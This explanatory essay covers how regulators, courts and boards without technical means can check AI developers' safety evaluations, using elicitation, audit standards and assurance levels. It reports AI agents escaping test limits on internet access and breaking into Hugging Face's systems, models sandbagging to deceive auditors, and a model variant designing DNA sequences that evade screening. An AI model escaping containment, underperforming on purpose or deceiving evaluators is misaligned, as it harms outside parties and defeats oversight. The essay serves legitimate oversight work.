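# Verifying AI Developers' Safety Evaluations Without the Technical Means to Check Them

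## Safety evaluations and the overseer who cannot repeat them

A safety evaluation is a test, or a set of tests, meant to show whether an AI model has dangerous abilities or behaves dangerously. It might check whether the model can break into computer networks or guide an amateur through laboratory work on a virus, or whether it lies to users or does things nobody asked it to do. Companies that build the most capable models run these tests on their own models and use the results to decide whether, and in what form, to release them.

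An incident in July 2026 gave outsiders a strong reason to want more than a company's own assurances. During an internal test, OpenAI's agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own) got around limits on internet access and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists this among several recent cases in which agents escaped weak internal controls and reached outside systems. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and executives of six firms signed a White House document promising to work with an external auditor or evaluator, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published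 on 16 November, named the first four groups to take part.

Those evaluators are experts, but the bodies that have to act on their findings, or on a developer's own reports, often are not. Such a body is a lay overseer, with the authority to enforce agreed procedures but without the expertise, access or equipment to judge the tests themselves. A state agency is in this position if it has to enforce a statute such as the Illinois law that requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. A court may soon be in the same position, since California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general calls a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A committee of a developer's own board may receive an evaluator's gravest findings and have to act on them without its own laboratory. If states ever create a treaty body for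 AI, patterned on international nuclear inspection, it might have to satisfy rival governments about models that no developer would let it take away.

### One evaluation from start to finish

A safety evaluation begins with a feared harm. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the British government's AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025), is a good guide to the steps. The institute's testers try to trace a pathway to harm: who would do the damage, what stops them today, and what help from a model would remove that obstacle. For example, a person with little training who wants to grow a dangerous virus may have a written protocol and still fail in the lab, because the cells die and the protocol doesn't explain why. A model that could diagnose the failure would remove that obstacle, so the evaluation should measure how well the model troubleshoots.

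Nobody can safely test the harm itself, so evaluators write stand-in tasks. For example, the Virology Capabilities Test from SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, asks 322 questions about practical laboratory problems but leaves out openly hazardous material. It therefore measures an ability close to the dangerous one, and virologists have to judge how close.

Elicitation is the effort testers make, through prompts, tools, further training or repeated attempts, to bring out the most a model can do. A low score can mean that the model is weak or that the tester did not try very hard, and a reader cannot tell which from the score alone. The AI Security Institute rewords prompts, trains the model further on similar tasks, breaks its safeguards, and runs it in software that gives it web access and queries it repeatedly. Even with these methods, the institute judged that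 it was far from getting as much out of a model as a determined user might. A score will be too high if testers tune the model on the same tasks they later use to score it, so the institute keeps the two sets of tasks separate. NAAIMES (2026), a network of public institutes from nine countries and the European Union, has since written guidance for outside evaluators that covers how to refine elicitation over repeated rounds.

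SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a task that asked OpenAI's model to design genetic sequences that evade the screening tools of companies that sell synthetic DNA. The version OpenAI planned to launch refused. A variant without trained-in refusals set a new high score on the task and got past a commercial screening algorithm on the large majority of attempts, though by a known method that would be inconvenient in practice. A tester with only the launch version would have recorded a refusal and learned nothing about the model's ability to do the task. OpenAI suggested ways to get the most out of its model, and SecureBio kept control of the testing methods.

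Human experts then mark the answers, or a second model does so using a marking scheme that experts wrote. Choices made in marking also affect the score. On another SecureBio test, about dangerous human pathogens, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 declined over 90% of the questions, but on the few it answered it did better than a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Opus 4 scores below 10% and looks harmless if the marker counts refusals as wrong answers, but it looks more capable than GPT-5.5 if the marker leaves them out.

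A percentage is also hard to interpret without a comparison. On the virology test, the same pre-release GPT-5.5 averaged 52.0% over at least ten runs. No human specialist who took the test scored higher, though the specialists often answered only part of it.

The last steps are the threshold and the decision. The AI Security Institute says it aims to define in advance which results cross the threshold. If a model's results cross it, the developer holds the model back, adds safeguards or restricts who may use it; otherwise, the developer goes ahead. The institute judged early on that the science was too young for an independent evaluation to certify a model as safe, and the companies and outside evaluators who spoke to NPR in autumn 2026 still called the science far from sufficient.

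### The developer's framework and the developer's advantage

A developer's safety framework is a policy that sets out which risks the company tests for, which results count as dangerous and what it will do in response. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), an account of practice among the Frontier Model Forum's member companies, describes the usual process as having two stages. Internal teams assess what the model can do, and then whether the safeguards are good enough. Outside testers can support either stage, largely at the developer's discretion. Anthropic's policy provides for external parties "as appropriate" and OpenAI's "when available and feasible", as quoted by Charnock and colleagues.

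OpenAI's hacking tests of its model Astra are an example of this internal work. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a replacement test from 20 serious and more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

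OpenAI's own staff noticed the problem with the first test, then wrote and ran the second. An outsider who saw only the perfect score would have had little reason to doubt it. An outsider would also have little way of knowing what went into training, which version of the model was tested, how many runs the team discarded, or how staff use the model before anyone else can, all of which bear on a result. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. They do not think publication alone would fix this, since companies have good reason to keep some details confidential and interpreting the rest takes expert judgement.

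Outsiders sometimes get more access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models, the raw text those models produce while reasoning, and non-public information about how staff use and monitor them. The companies approved which of the non-public facts METR could disclose.

### Expertise, access, equipment and time

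To repeat a developer's test, an overseer would need people who understand it, a way to query the model, computers to run the test on and enough time. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice from France's evaluation institute, which lists the same four as the resources evaluators have to ration. Shortages of these resources have different causes, and supplying one does little for the others, though people tend to describe them together as a lack of "capacity".

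An overseer without expertise cannot tell a good test from a bad one, even with all the documentation. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks an auditor with a million documents gets as much done as one with none. He wants auditors to have people they can question, and an audit team that matches the development team role for role. The remedy, then, is to hire or borrow specialists, but they are scarce. The head of Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, told NPR that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British safety-assurance consultancy, also told NPR that anyone with the right expertise has probably already had contact with the companies.

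An evaluator's access depends on its power. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had experts on site at OpenAI for six days after the Hugging Face break-in, but they could not query the model involved, as Charnock and colleagues note. More training or a bigger budget would not have changed that, though a legal right of entry or a contract with firm terms might have. Some contracts are much firmer than others. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that, under the arrangements OpenAI announced in November, the company may withhold information from the evaluator Apollo Research on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and chooses which staff Apollo may interview.

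The main obstacle to obtaining computing equipment is money. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one large exercise cost about $40,000 for 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine sets of tests. That is under two dollars a run, which a public agency could afford. But costs vary widely. A single pass through one demanding set of tasks can cost $2,829 on a leading model, and another project found a 33-fold difference in cost on identical tasks, depending on the software around the model. Since that software is part of elicitation, an overseer on a tight budget may end up running a weaker test than the developer did. A grant would fix this, and so would free use of the developer's machines, but free use can create a conflict of interest. METR has disclosed that it does not pay for all the computing it uses through companies' products, and that this gives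 it an incentive to keep relations cordial.

Even well-equipped evaluators can run short of time. SecureBio had biologists and access to Astra before its release. OpenAI agreed to five business days of testing, but SecureBio received four, according to the disclosure that NPR describes. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of outside evaluations, 20 business days or more are often necessary. The AI Security Institute estimated that automated tests take a few days, while the most thorough level of testing, which includes expert probing and sometimes trials on human volunteers, takes several weeks. Extra staff can shorten some of this work. The direct remedy is a rule that delays release until the testing period ends, and someone must have the power to enforce it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the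 companies currently "have all the bargaining power".

### An invented case

Suppose a developer is close to releasing a new model and has agreed with an overseer on how to test it for dangerous biological ability. The developer will run its release candidate, the version it intends to ship, on 200 biology tasks under three elicitation settings: a plain prompt, a prompt with web search and coding tools, and the same tools with several attempts at each task. It will report every run, and it will withhold the release if the model scores 60% or more under any setting.

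The overseer has the authority to hold the developer to these terms, but it employs no biologists or machine-learning engineers and has neither a copy of the model nor hardware that could run one. The planned release is two weeks away.

The developer runs the tests and gives the overseer a file of results. The highest score is 82 out of 200 tasks (41%), below the agreement's limit of 120. The overseer must then work out what it can conclude from the file.

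## Whether a procedure was followed and whether it was adequate

The developer in the invented case will probably announce that its model passed. Before repeating or disputing this, the overseer needs to know what kind of checking would support it. Brundage and colleagues define four terms for checking. Verification is confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, such as a figure for the computing power a company used in training. Evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it. An assessment involves verification, evaluation or both. An audit is a systematic assessment in which a qualified party examines an organisation's records, activities, technology and claims, so that others can rely on the organisation's statements or know that it meets a standard. Brundage and colleagues grade the depth of audits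 on four AI Assurance Levels.

By these definitions, the overseer can do some verification but very little evaluation. It can confirm that 82 is less than 120, but it cannot measure anything about the model.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) separates reviews of compliance from reviews of adequacy. A compliance review checks whether a company does what its own safety framework requires. An adequacy review assesses whether the framework, as the company carries it out, is good enough to control the risk. A company can pass one and fail the other. For example, it could break its rules without endangering anyone by skipping a required test on a harmless model, or it could faithfully apply a threshold that is too high and may still release something dangerous.

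### Seven claims in one sentence

The statement "the model passed its safety evaluation" combines seven claims:

1. The developer ran the test.
2. It ran the test on the model it released.
3. It followed the agreed protocol.
4. It reported all the results.
5. Its decision followed the agreed rule.
6. The test would have revealed the danger if the danger existed.
7. The threshold and the response keep the risk acceptable.

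Claims 1 to 5 are procedural because they concern whether the developer did what it had agreed to do, while claims 6 and 7 are substantive because they concern the danger itself.

The overseer needs dated logs of the model's answers to establish that the developer ran the biology test. The agreement requires 200 tasks under three settings, so the logs should contain at least 600 answers, and more because one setting allows repeated attempts. Anyone can count entries and read dates. Someone could forge a log, but they would also need a computing bill of the right size and colleagues willing to give the same account of the days in the log.

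The overseer also needs to know which model produced the answers. A model is essentially a large file of numbers, and ordinary software can compute a fingerprint of that file. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that changes if anything in the file changes. If the developer records it at the test and again at release, a clerk can check whether the two match. The overseer must still trust whoever computes the fingerprints, and the developer could train the model further in the two weeks before release.

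To check the protocol, the overseer compares the settings in the logs with those in the agreement. It can easily see whether web search was on, but the agreement requires only "several attempts at each task" and doesn't say how many or how to score them. Suppose the model has a one-in-five chance of solving any task on any attempt. It would score about 20% with one attempt per task, or with five attempts averaged. If the five attempts are independent and the model gets credit for a task when any attempt succeeds, it would score 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, which is over the limit. A layperson could check whether the developer followed any of these scoring rules if the agreement specified one, but might not notice that it doesn't.

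It is harder to establish that the developer reported every run, because the overseer is looking for omissions. If the testing software numbers every run automatically, anyone can spot a gap in the numbers. The overseer can also check that the computing bill roughly matches the cost of the reported runs. Neither check would catch a test run on a separate account. If run 14 is missing and the developer explains that it crashed, the overseer may need an engineer to judge whether the error records support that.

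The claim about the decision is the easiest to check. The overseer needs the scores, the signed decision and the dates of both. The dates matter because a manager who signed before the last run finished could not have taken the full results into account.

Whether the test would have revealed the danger depends on how well the 200 tasks predict what a person could do in a laboratory, and on how close the testers came to getting the model's best performance. The developer can supply documents on both, but assessing them takes a biologist and a machine-learning engineer. Even they may disagree, since a test can miss a danger for reasons that don't appear in accurate records.

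Anyone defending the 60% threshold would have to show how a score on the tasks relates to the likelihood and scale of an attack, and that withholding the release is enough when the company's own staff may already be using the model. Specialists have to supply the estimates this requires. A public body has a better claim than a virologist to decide how much risk the public should accept, but it cannot decide sensibly without those estimates.

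### "The same model" and "reasonable effort"

Some requirements sound procedural but depend on a technical judgement. One is the requirement that a company test the model it releases, as a dispute over Google's Deep Think shows. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) described Deep Think as an optional setting of Gemini 3 Pro that improves its performance on complex problems. Google released an upgraded version in February 2026. The upgrade scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, which campaigns on AI companies' safety policies. Google's framework required new evaluations when an update brought "a material increase in performance".

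A Google spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older model and that the existing evaluations therefore covered it. The spokesperson later added that Google had run further safety tests. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Google corrected its first statement and then said the upgrade did not trigger the framework's requirements. A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on that model all along.

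Comparing fingerprints would not have settled the matter, because the fingerprint can stay the same while the model performs much better, for example when the surrounding software gives it longer to work on each problem. A trivial correction to the weights, meanwhile, can change the fingerprint. The overseer needs to know whether a change affects how dangerous the model is, and a large improvement in abstract reasoning may or may not carry over to virology.

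California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) calls for a similar judgement. It requires a large developer to publish a report before deploying a new or "substantially modified" model, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A lay overseer would do better with a blunter rule, such as requiring a new test after any change to the weights or to the time the model may spend on a problem, although developers would then repeat many tests after harmless changes.

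"Reasonable elicitation effort" raises a similar problem, because only someone who knows what a skilled team would have tried can tell whether the effort was reasonable. If the biology agreement had used that phrase instead of listing three settings, the overseer could still count staff hours, attempts and dollars, but a week of rewording prompts may reveal less of what the model can do than an afternoon spent giving it the right tool. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) includes elicitation among its indicators and has a panel of seven AI researchers and governance specialists grade nine companies.

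A company and its critics may agree on the facts but disagree about what a rule means. OpenAI classed GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026, as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that under OpenAI's framework this classification triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims its developer did not intend. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI disputed having broken the law. According to Gallagher, OpenAI argued that the wording was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards applied only to models that can also act autonomously over long periods. OpenAI also said it had no robust way to measure that ability. An overseer with the power to interpret the framework could have ruled on the wording, but if it had accepted OpenAI's reading, it would then have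 needed a measurement that OpenAI could not make reliably.

### Making a framework checkable

Homewood and colleagues sort the information a reviewer can use into four kinds:

- Structural information shows how a company intends to govern itself. It includes organisation charts, board minutes and signed statements from management.
- Procedural information shows how the company puts those intentions into practice, through process documents, internal reports and approval emails.
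- Operational information shows what happens day to day. Reviewers get it by interviewing staff, sitting in on meetings or following a piece of work from start to finish.
- Technical information comes from the models and the systems around them, and includes evaluation results, system logs and the reviewer's own tests.

Structural documents are easy to provide and easy for a layperson to read, but they rarely reveal a breach. Board minutes might record that the directors discussed a biology test without showing that anyone ran it. The logs that would show this are technical information, and Homewood and colleagues rate them as highly confidential. Interviews can uncover facts that nobody wrote down, but employees may withhold information because they fear retaliation or because their pay depends on the release.

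The easiest way for a reviewer to compare the information with the framework is to grade each commitment as written, for example as "compliant" or "partially compliant". If the commitment is vague, the grade will depend heavily on the reviewer's interpretation.

A control framework replaces each commitment with specific measures that the reviewer can mark as present or absent. In an example from Homewood and colleagues, the objective is to keep a model's safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the model's risk is acceptable) accurate after release. The controls include two named monitors, a quarterly review of possible threats and a meeting after each release. The company puts the controls in place beforehand, and the reviewer tests a random selection of them and notes any deviations.

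A process maturity framework grades how well a company carries out a process, usually on five levels. For example, a company might have committed to forecasting when its models will reach dangerous capabilities. At the lowest level, it makes few forecasts or none. At the third level, which is often the target, it consistently follows a fully described process and uses the forecasts in its decisions. At the top level, its forecasts are as accurate as those of the best human forecasters. Homewood and colleagues think this is more than a compliance review needs, because the company has to define several levels and compliance requires only one.

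They combine these choices into three packages:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Large accounting firm | Accounting firm and AI evaluation firm | Accounting firm and specialists from several fields |
| Information | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four kinds |
| Method | Grade the framework as written | Light control framework | Detailed control framework |
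| Made public | That a review took place | Overall result | Summary report |
| If the company fails | No delay | Delay certain actions until it complies in a few key areas | Delay certain actions until it complies in a wider set of key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

A lay overseer could manage only the minimalist package alone. Homewood and colleagues rate the large accounting firms high on compliance work and low on AI expertise, and note that adding an evaluation firm helps little if the reviewer sees only structural information. But the minimalist package also provides the least assurance. A control framework usually needs more detailed records, so an overseer that wants yes-or-no questions must first obtain more sensitive information.

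The drafting matters as much as the access. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists among the core components of such frameworks protocols to detect when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability "throughout the model lifecycle". Taken alone, that phrase gives a reviewer little to check. For the invented biology case, an overseer could replace it with three controls:

- The developer runs the agreed test on every release candidate, and again every three months while the model is in use, and files the dated results within five working days.
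- A named employee from outside the product team signs each set of results, along with the model's fingerprint and the test settings.
- If any score reaches 50%, the developer tells the overseer within two working days and releases nothing until it has run the test again.

A clerk could check all three controls, but they are narrower than the original commitment. The commitment applied "throughout the model lifecycle", while the controls require a test before release and one every quarter, so a new tool that makes the model more dangerous a week after a test could go unexamined for almost three months. The commitment to "detect" has become a requirement to run the test, which the developer can do faithfully even if the test is poor. None of the controls covers dangers outside biology. Homewood and colleagues warn that rigid controls can make it harder for a company to respond to emerging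 risks, and that writing and updating them costs money. The overseer could keep the broad commitment alongside the controls and ask specialists to review it from time to time, although that part would again depend on their judgement.

### Perfect compliance with a weak framework

A company can only breach a commitment it has made. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined what twelve companies had committed to. The researchers, all from SaferAI, drew up 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They grouped the criteria into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. They scored each company's framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, giving lower marks for discretionary wording such as "we may consider" than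 for "we will". Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two more checked it for consistency.

The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. A company that adopted the best provision from the twelve frameworks on every criterion would score 54%, which means that much of the shortfall comes from lacking provisions that at least one competitor has already written down.

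These percentages rate companies' documents, not how dangerous the companies are, so a careless company with a detailed framework scores higher than a careful one with a thin framework. The researchers also scored whether a provision exists, so a company earns credit for having a threshold even if the threshold is far too high. The scores depend heavily on judgement. A "partially addressed" provision gets 25% and a "moderately addressed" one gets 50%, and the researchers concede that reasonable people could disagree about which applies. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third with 24%.

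Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational, and low marks are unsurprising in a young field. The scores also reflect policies at the time of assessment, and in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the one they had assessed. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that several companies had published fuller frameworks, but that some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear decision-making authority.

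If a framework commits a company only to "consider" a pause, the company complies by considering one. California's SB 53 may not require anything firmer. According to a state Assembly analysis written before it became law, the bill set no particular standards for developers' plans. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Gallagher, a campaigner, calls it much thinner than the company's existing policy and argues that an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance because the company designed the framework to be easy to pass. The claim about Anthropic's motives is Gallagher's interpretation, but Stelling and colleagues also judged the older policy more comprehensive.

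A precise rule can be weak too. In August 2025 xAI adopted a framework that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. About a week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9%. Drew reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that AI Lab Watch, a watchdog, found the breach in company documents. xAI replied that the threshold did not apply to a coding model. Gallagher puts a later xAI model at 49%, just under the limit. That model complied with the rule, but few people would call a model honest if it lies in almost half of its test cases.

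### Breaches that dates and missing documents reveal

Outsiders can sometimes check whether a developer followed a procedure without seeing any test results. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and promoted it as its most capable model. On 9 April, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported that Google had still not published a model card, the document that describes a model's safety tests and limitations. At the White House in July 2023, Google had pledged to publish such reports for all major releases more powerful than the current state of the art. It made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct later that year and at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. The reporters' case rested only on the launch date, the written promises and the absence of the report.

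Google's spokesperson said that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Nobody could tell from the report's absence whether the testing was thorough or what it had found. Google could also argue that it had not broken the 2023 pledge, which, as Nolan and Kahn describe it, did not say how soon a report had to appear. SB 53 removes that ambiguity for large developers by requiring the report before deployment.

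An allegation from September 2026 rests on the same kind of evidence. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of failing to publish promised risk assessments, including one for loss of control. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian account of the Fortune report, gives the details. In May, OpenAI published a framework that requires it to rate each new model from one to three in four categories of risk. The Midas Project found no such ratings in the documents for GPT-5.6, its preview version or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI disputes this reading of its obligations and says it complies with the law. It evaluated the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which, according to the Midas Project, has no separate assessment for loss of control. Anyone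 can check whether the documents contain the ratings, but someone with legal authority has to decide whether an evaluation under one framework satisfies a promise made in another.

In its lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in, California alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI*, 2026). Documents alone are unlikely to settle whether the environment was flawed, so the court will probably have to hear from engineers who know how to keep an AI agent off the internet.

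## What an outside auditor's report certifies

An overseer that cannot judge a developer's records can have an auditor examine them and sign a report. The kind of work the two sides agreed on determines what the auditor commits to by signing. Accountants' professional standards define the main kinds, and some of those standards apply to any subject, including the testing of AI models.

### Findings, limited assurance and reasonable assurance

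The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board writes standards that accountants follow in many countries. Its ISRS 4400 governs agreed-upon procedures, in which a client and a practitioner agree on a list of steps, and the practitioner performs them and reports the result of each. The practitioner gives no opinion on what the results mean as a whole. The steps must be specific enough that two practitioners would get equivalent results, and the client must acknowledge that the steps suit its purpose.

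In the invented biology case, the practitioner might report that the fingerprints of the tested and released models match, that the log has an answer to every task under every setting, and that run 14 is missing. The report could include the developer's explanation that the run crashed, but the practitioner would not judge whether to believe it. This gives a lay overseer facts it can understand, but the overseer has to decide what they mean, and it had to think of the steps in the first place. The practitioner has no duty to look for a gap in the run numbers unless the overseer asked for that check.

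ISAE 3000 covers engagements in which the practitioner reaches a conclusion about something other than past financial statements, with either reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, and states the conclusion positively, saying that in the practitioner's opinion the developer complied with the testing agreement in all material respects. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk of being wrong and states the conclusion negatively, saying that nothing has come to the practitioner's attention to suggest that the developer failed to comply. A hurried reader may miss the difference, but the negative conclusion is weaker evidence of compliance because a practitioner who examines less is less likely to notice a failure.

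A practitioner can give either kind of assurance only if there are suitable criteria for judging the subject. Among other things, the criteria must be complete, and reliable enough for different practitioners to apply them consistently. The biology agreement doesn't meet these requirements because it doesn't say how to score repeated attempts. A careful practitioner would insist on a scoring rule before accepting the work, so the overseer has a reason to involve a practitioner while still drafting the agreement.

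Even reasonable assurance that a developer followed its framework covers only compliance. To give assurance that the framework itself is adequate, the auditor would need criteria for judging it, and no standard-setter has produced any that the field accepts.

Practitioners can also qualify a conclusion, reach an adverse one, or disclaim any conclusion because they could not get enough evidence. These types of conclusion are useful signals for readers without expertise. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to follow the same practice and draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without good reason. An accountant who met a significant refusal of the kind OpenAI's terms with Apollo Research allow would have to say in the conclusion that the evidence was incomplete. An AI evaluator who has not committed to such a standard can leave this out or put it in a footnote.

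### Tests of controls and substantive tests

Auditors gather much of their evidence in two ways. In a test of controls, they check whether a safeguard inside the company worked, such as a rule that a second manager must approve each large payment. In a substantive test, they check the reported figure itself, perhaps by asking the bank to confirm a balance. In a safety evaluation, checking that a named employee signed every set of biology results is a test of controls, while regrading a sample of the model's answers or rerunning some of the 200 tasks on the same model is a substantive test.

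Auditors' "substantive tests" are easy to confuse with tests of the substantive claims, which concern the danger itself. Recounting the 82 correct answers is a substantive test, but it only helps to show that the developer reported its results accurately. An auditor could recount, re-mark and rerun everything and still not know whether the 200 tasks are a good guide to what someone could do in a laboratory. A lay overseer could do the recount without help, but would need a biologist for the marking and access to the model for the rerun.

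Auditors usually test controls on a sample, which works best when the control operates often. Suppose an auditor picks 60 payments at random from many thousands and finds that all were approved. If 5% of all payments lacked approval, the chance of this result would be only 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, so the auditor can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 5%. An AI developer, however, may release only five major models a year. The auditor can check all five sign-offs and be certain about those, but five clean results are weak evidence about the sixth. A control that failed 45% of the time would still work five times in a row about once in twenty tries.

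### The audit risk model

How much testing an auditor needs depends on how likely the statement is to be wrong in the first place. Auditors reason about this with a simple formula:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that a serious error exists and the auditor fails to notice it. Inherent risk is the chance that such an error would arise if the company had no controls. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls fail to prevent or correct the error, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests miss an error that remains.

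Suppose the error is a test result that understates the model's score. The inherent risk is 0.4, because the scoring is complicated and the team is in a hurry, and the control risk is 0.5, because an internal reviewer catches half of these errors. The chance that the auditor receives a file with an uncorrected error is then 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. If the auditor wants an audit risk of 0.05, the detection risk can be no higher than 0.05 ÷ 0.2, or 0.25. The auditor's substantive tests therefore have to catch at least three in four of the remaining errors. An auditor who does no substantive testing has a detection risk of 1 and an audit risk of 0.2, four times the target.

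These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured inherent or control risk for AI safety evaluations. Even in financial auditing, auditors assess these risks by professional judgement, and the standards let them use words such as "low" and "high" instead of figures.

Better controls could in principle make up for the missing substantive tests. The internal reviewer could miss no more than one error in eight, since 0.4 × 0.125 is also 0.05. But the auditor would need evidence that the reviewer is that good, and five releases a year provide very little evidence. An auditor who has not tested the controls has no basis for relying on them and should set control risk at 1, which puts the audit risk at 0.4. International standards for financial audits require some substantive testing of every material item, however good the controls appear, because the auditor may have misjudged the risk and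 because managers can override controls.

Auditors apply the model to one assertion at a time, so a lay overseer's detection risk can be low for some of the seven claims and 1 for others. The overseer can compare dates, signatures, fingerprints and totals, and may catch most errors in them. It cannot itself test whether the biology tasks would have revealed the danger, so its detection risk for that claim is 1. Its confidence in that claim rests entirely on the developer's competence and internal review, however many dates and signatures check out. Averaging the claims into one overall level of confidence would hide this difference.

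The multiplication can also understate the risk. It gives the right answer if each factor is the chance that a stage fails given that the earlier stages have already failed. If the developer's testers, its internal reviewer and the outside auditor all learned their methods from the same few papers, an error that gets past the first two is more likely than average to get past the third. An auditor who estimates the three risks separately and multiplies them will therefore get too low a figure.

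This auditing model is already used outside accounting. The European Commission's rules for auditing very large online platforms, adopted in 2023 under the Digital Services Act, define audit risk in terms of inherent, control and detection risk and require a reasonable level of assurance. Those audits cover matters such as how a platform assesses the spread of illegal content, which is not much easier to quantify than the testing of an AI model.

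### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade audits of AI companies by how much the auditor can see and how much the auditor must take on trust.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents | The auditor's own tests for dangerous abilities; limited attempts to break the safeguards; interviews with key staff | Possible now |
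| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems; samples of training and testing logs; computing records; records of decisions | Rerunning a sample of the company's evaluations; checking that the audited and deployed models match; comparing practice with policy | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; relevant internal communications; authority to examine anything | Continuous automated monitoring; review of major decisions as the company makes them | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
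| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all systems; full access for several independent teams; entry to sites at short notice | Checks on the hardware itself; unannounced inspections; rewards for whistleblowers; attempts to defeat the monitoring | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1 the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of queries turned up no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. This is a negative statement, like an accountant's limited assurance, but "AAL-1" and "limited assurance" are not interchangeable terms. Brundage and colleagues concede that AAL-1 work would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards, that its conclusions go out of date quickly, and that readers can learn little from them about the company as a whole.

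An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers directly, and could report that it reproduced the company's own evaluations and confirmed that the company followed its release rule. That would cover much of the procedural claims, and should also expose a company that reported only its favourable results. But the auditor still assumes that the samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. AAL-2 auditors look for sandbagging, in which a model deceives them by performing below its ability during a test, but a company could still hide a training run from them.

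AAL-3 is the first level at which the auditor aims to detect deliberate deception by the company. An auditor at that level should catch most concealment, including any undisclosed major training run, as long as the records of computing use are good enough. A very suspicious reader would still not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high, because the company might have compromised the monitoring equipment. Only an AAL-4 auditor is supposed to be able to rule out deception that matters, and that level is modeled on arms-control treaty verification. The treaty body imagined earlier would need AAL-4, which Brundage and colleagues considered infeasible when they wrote.

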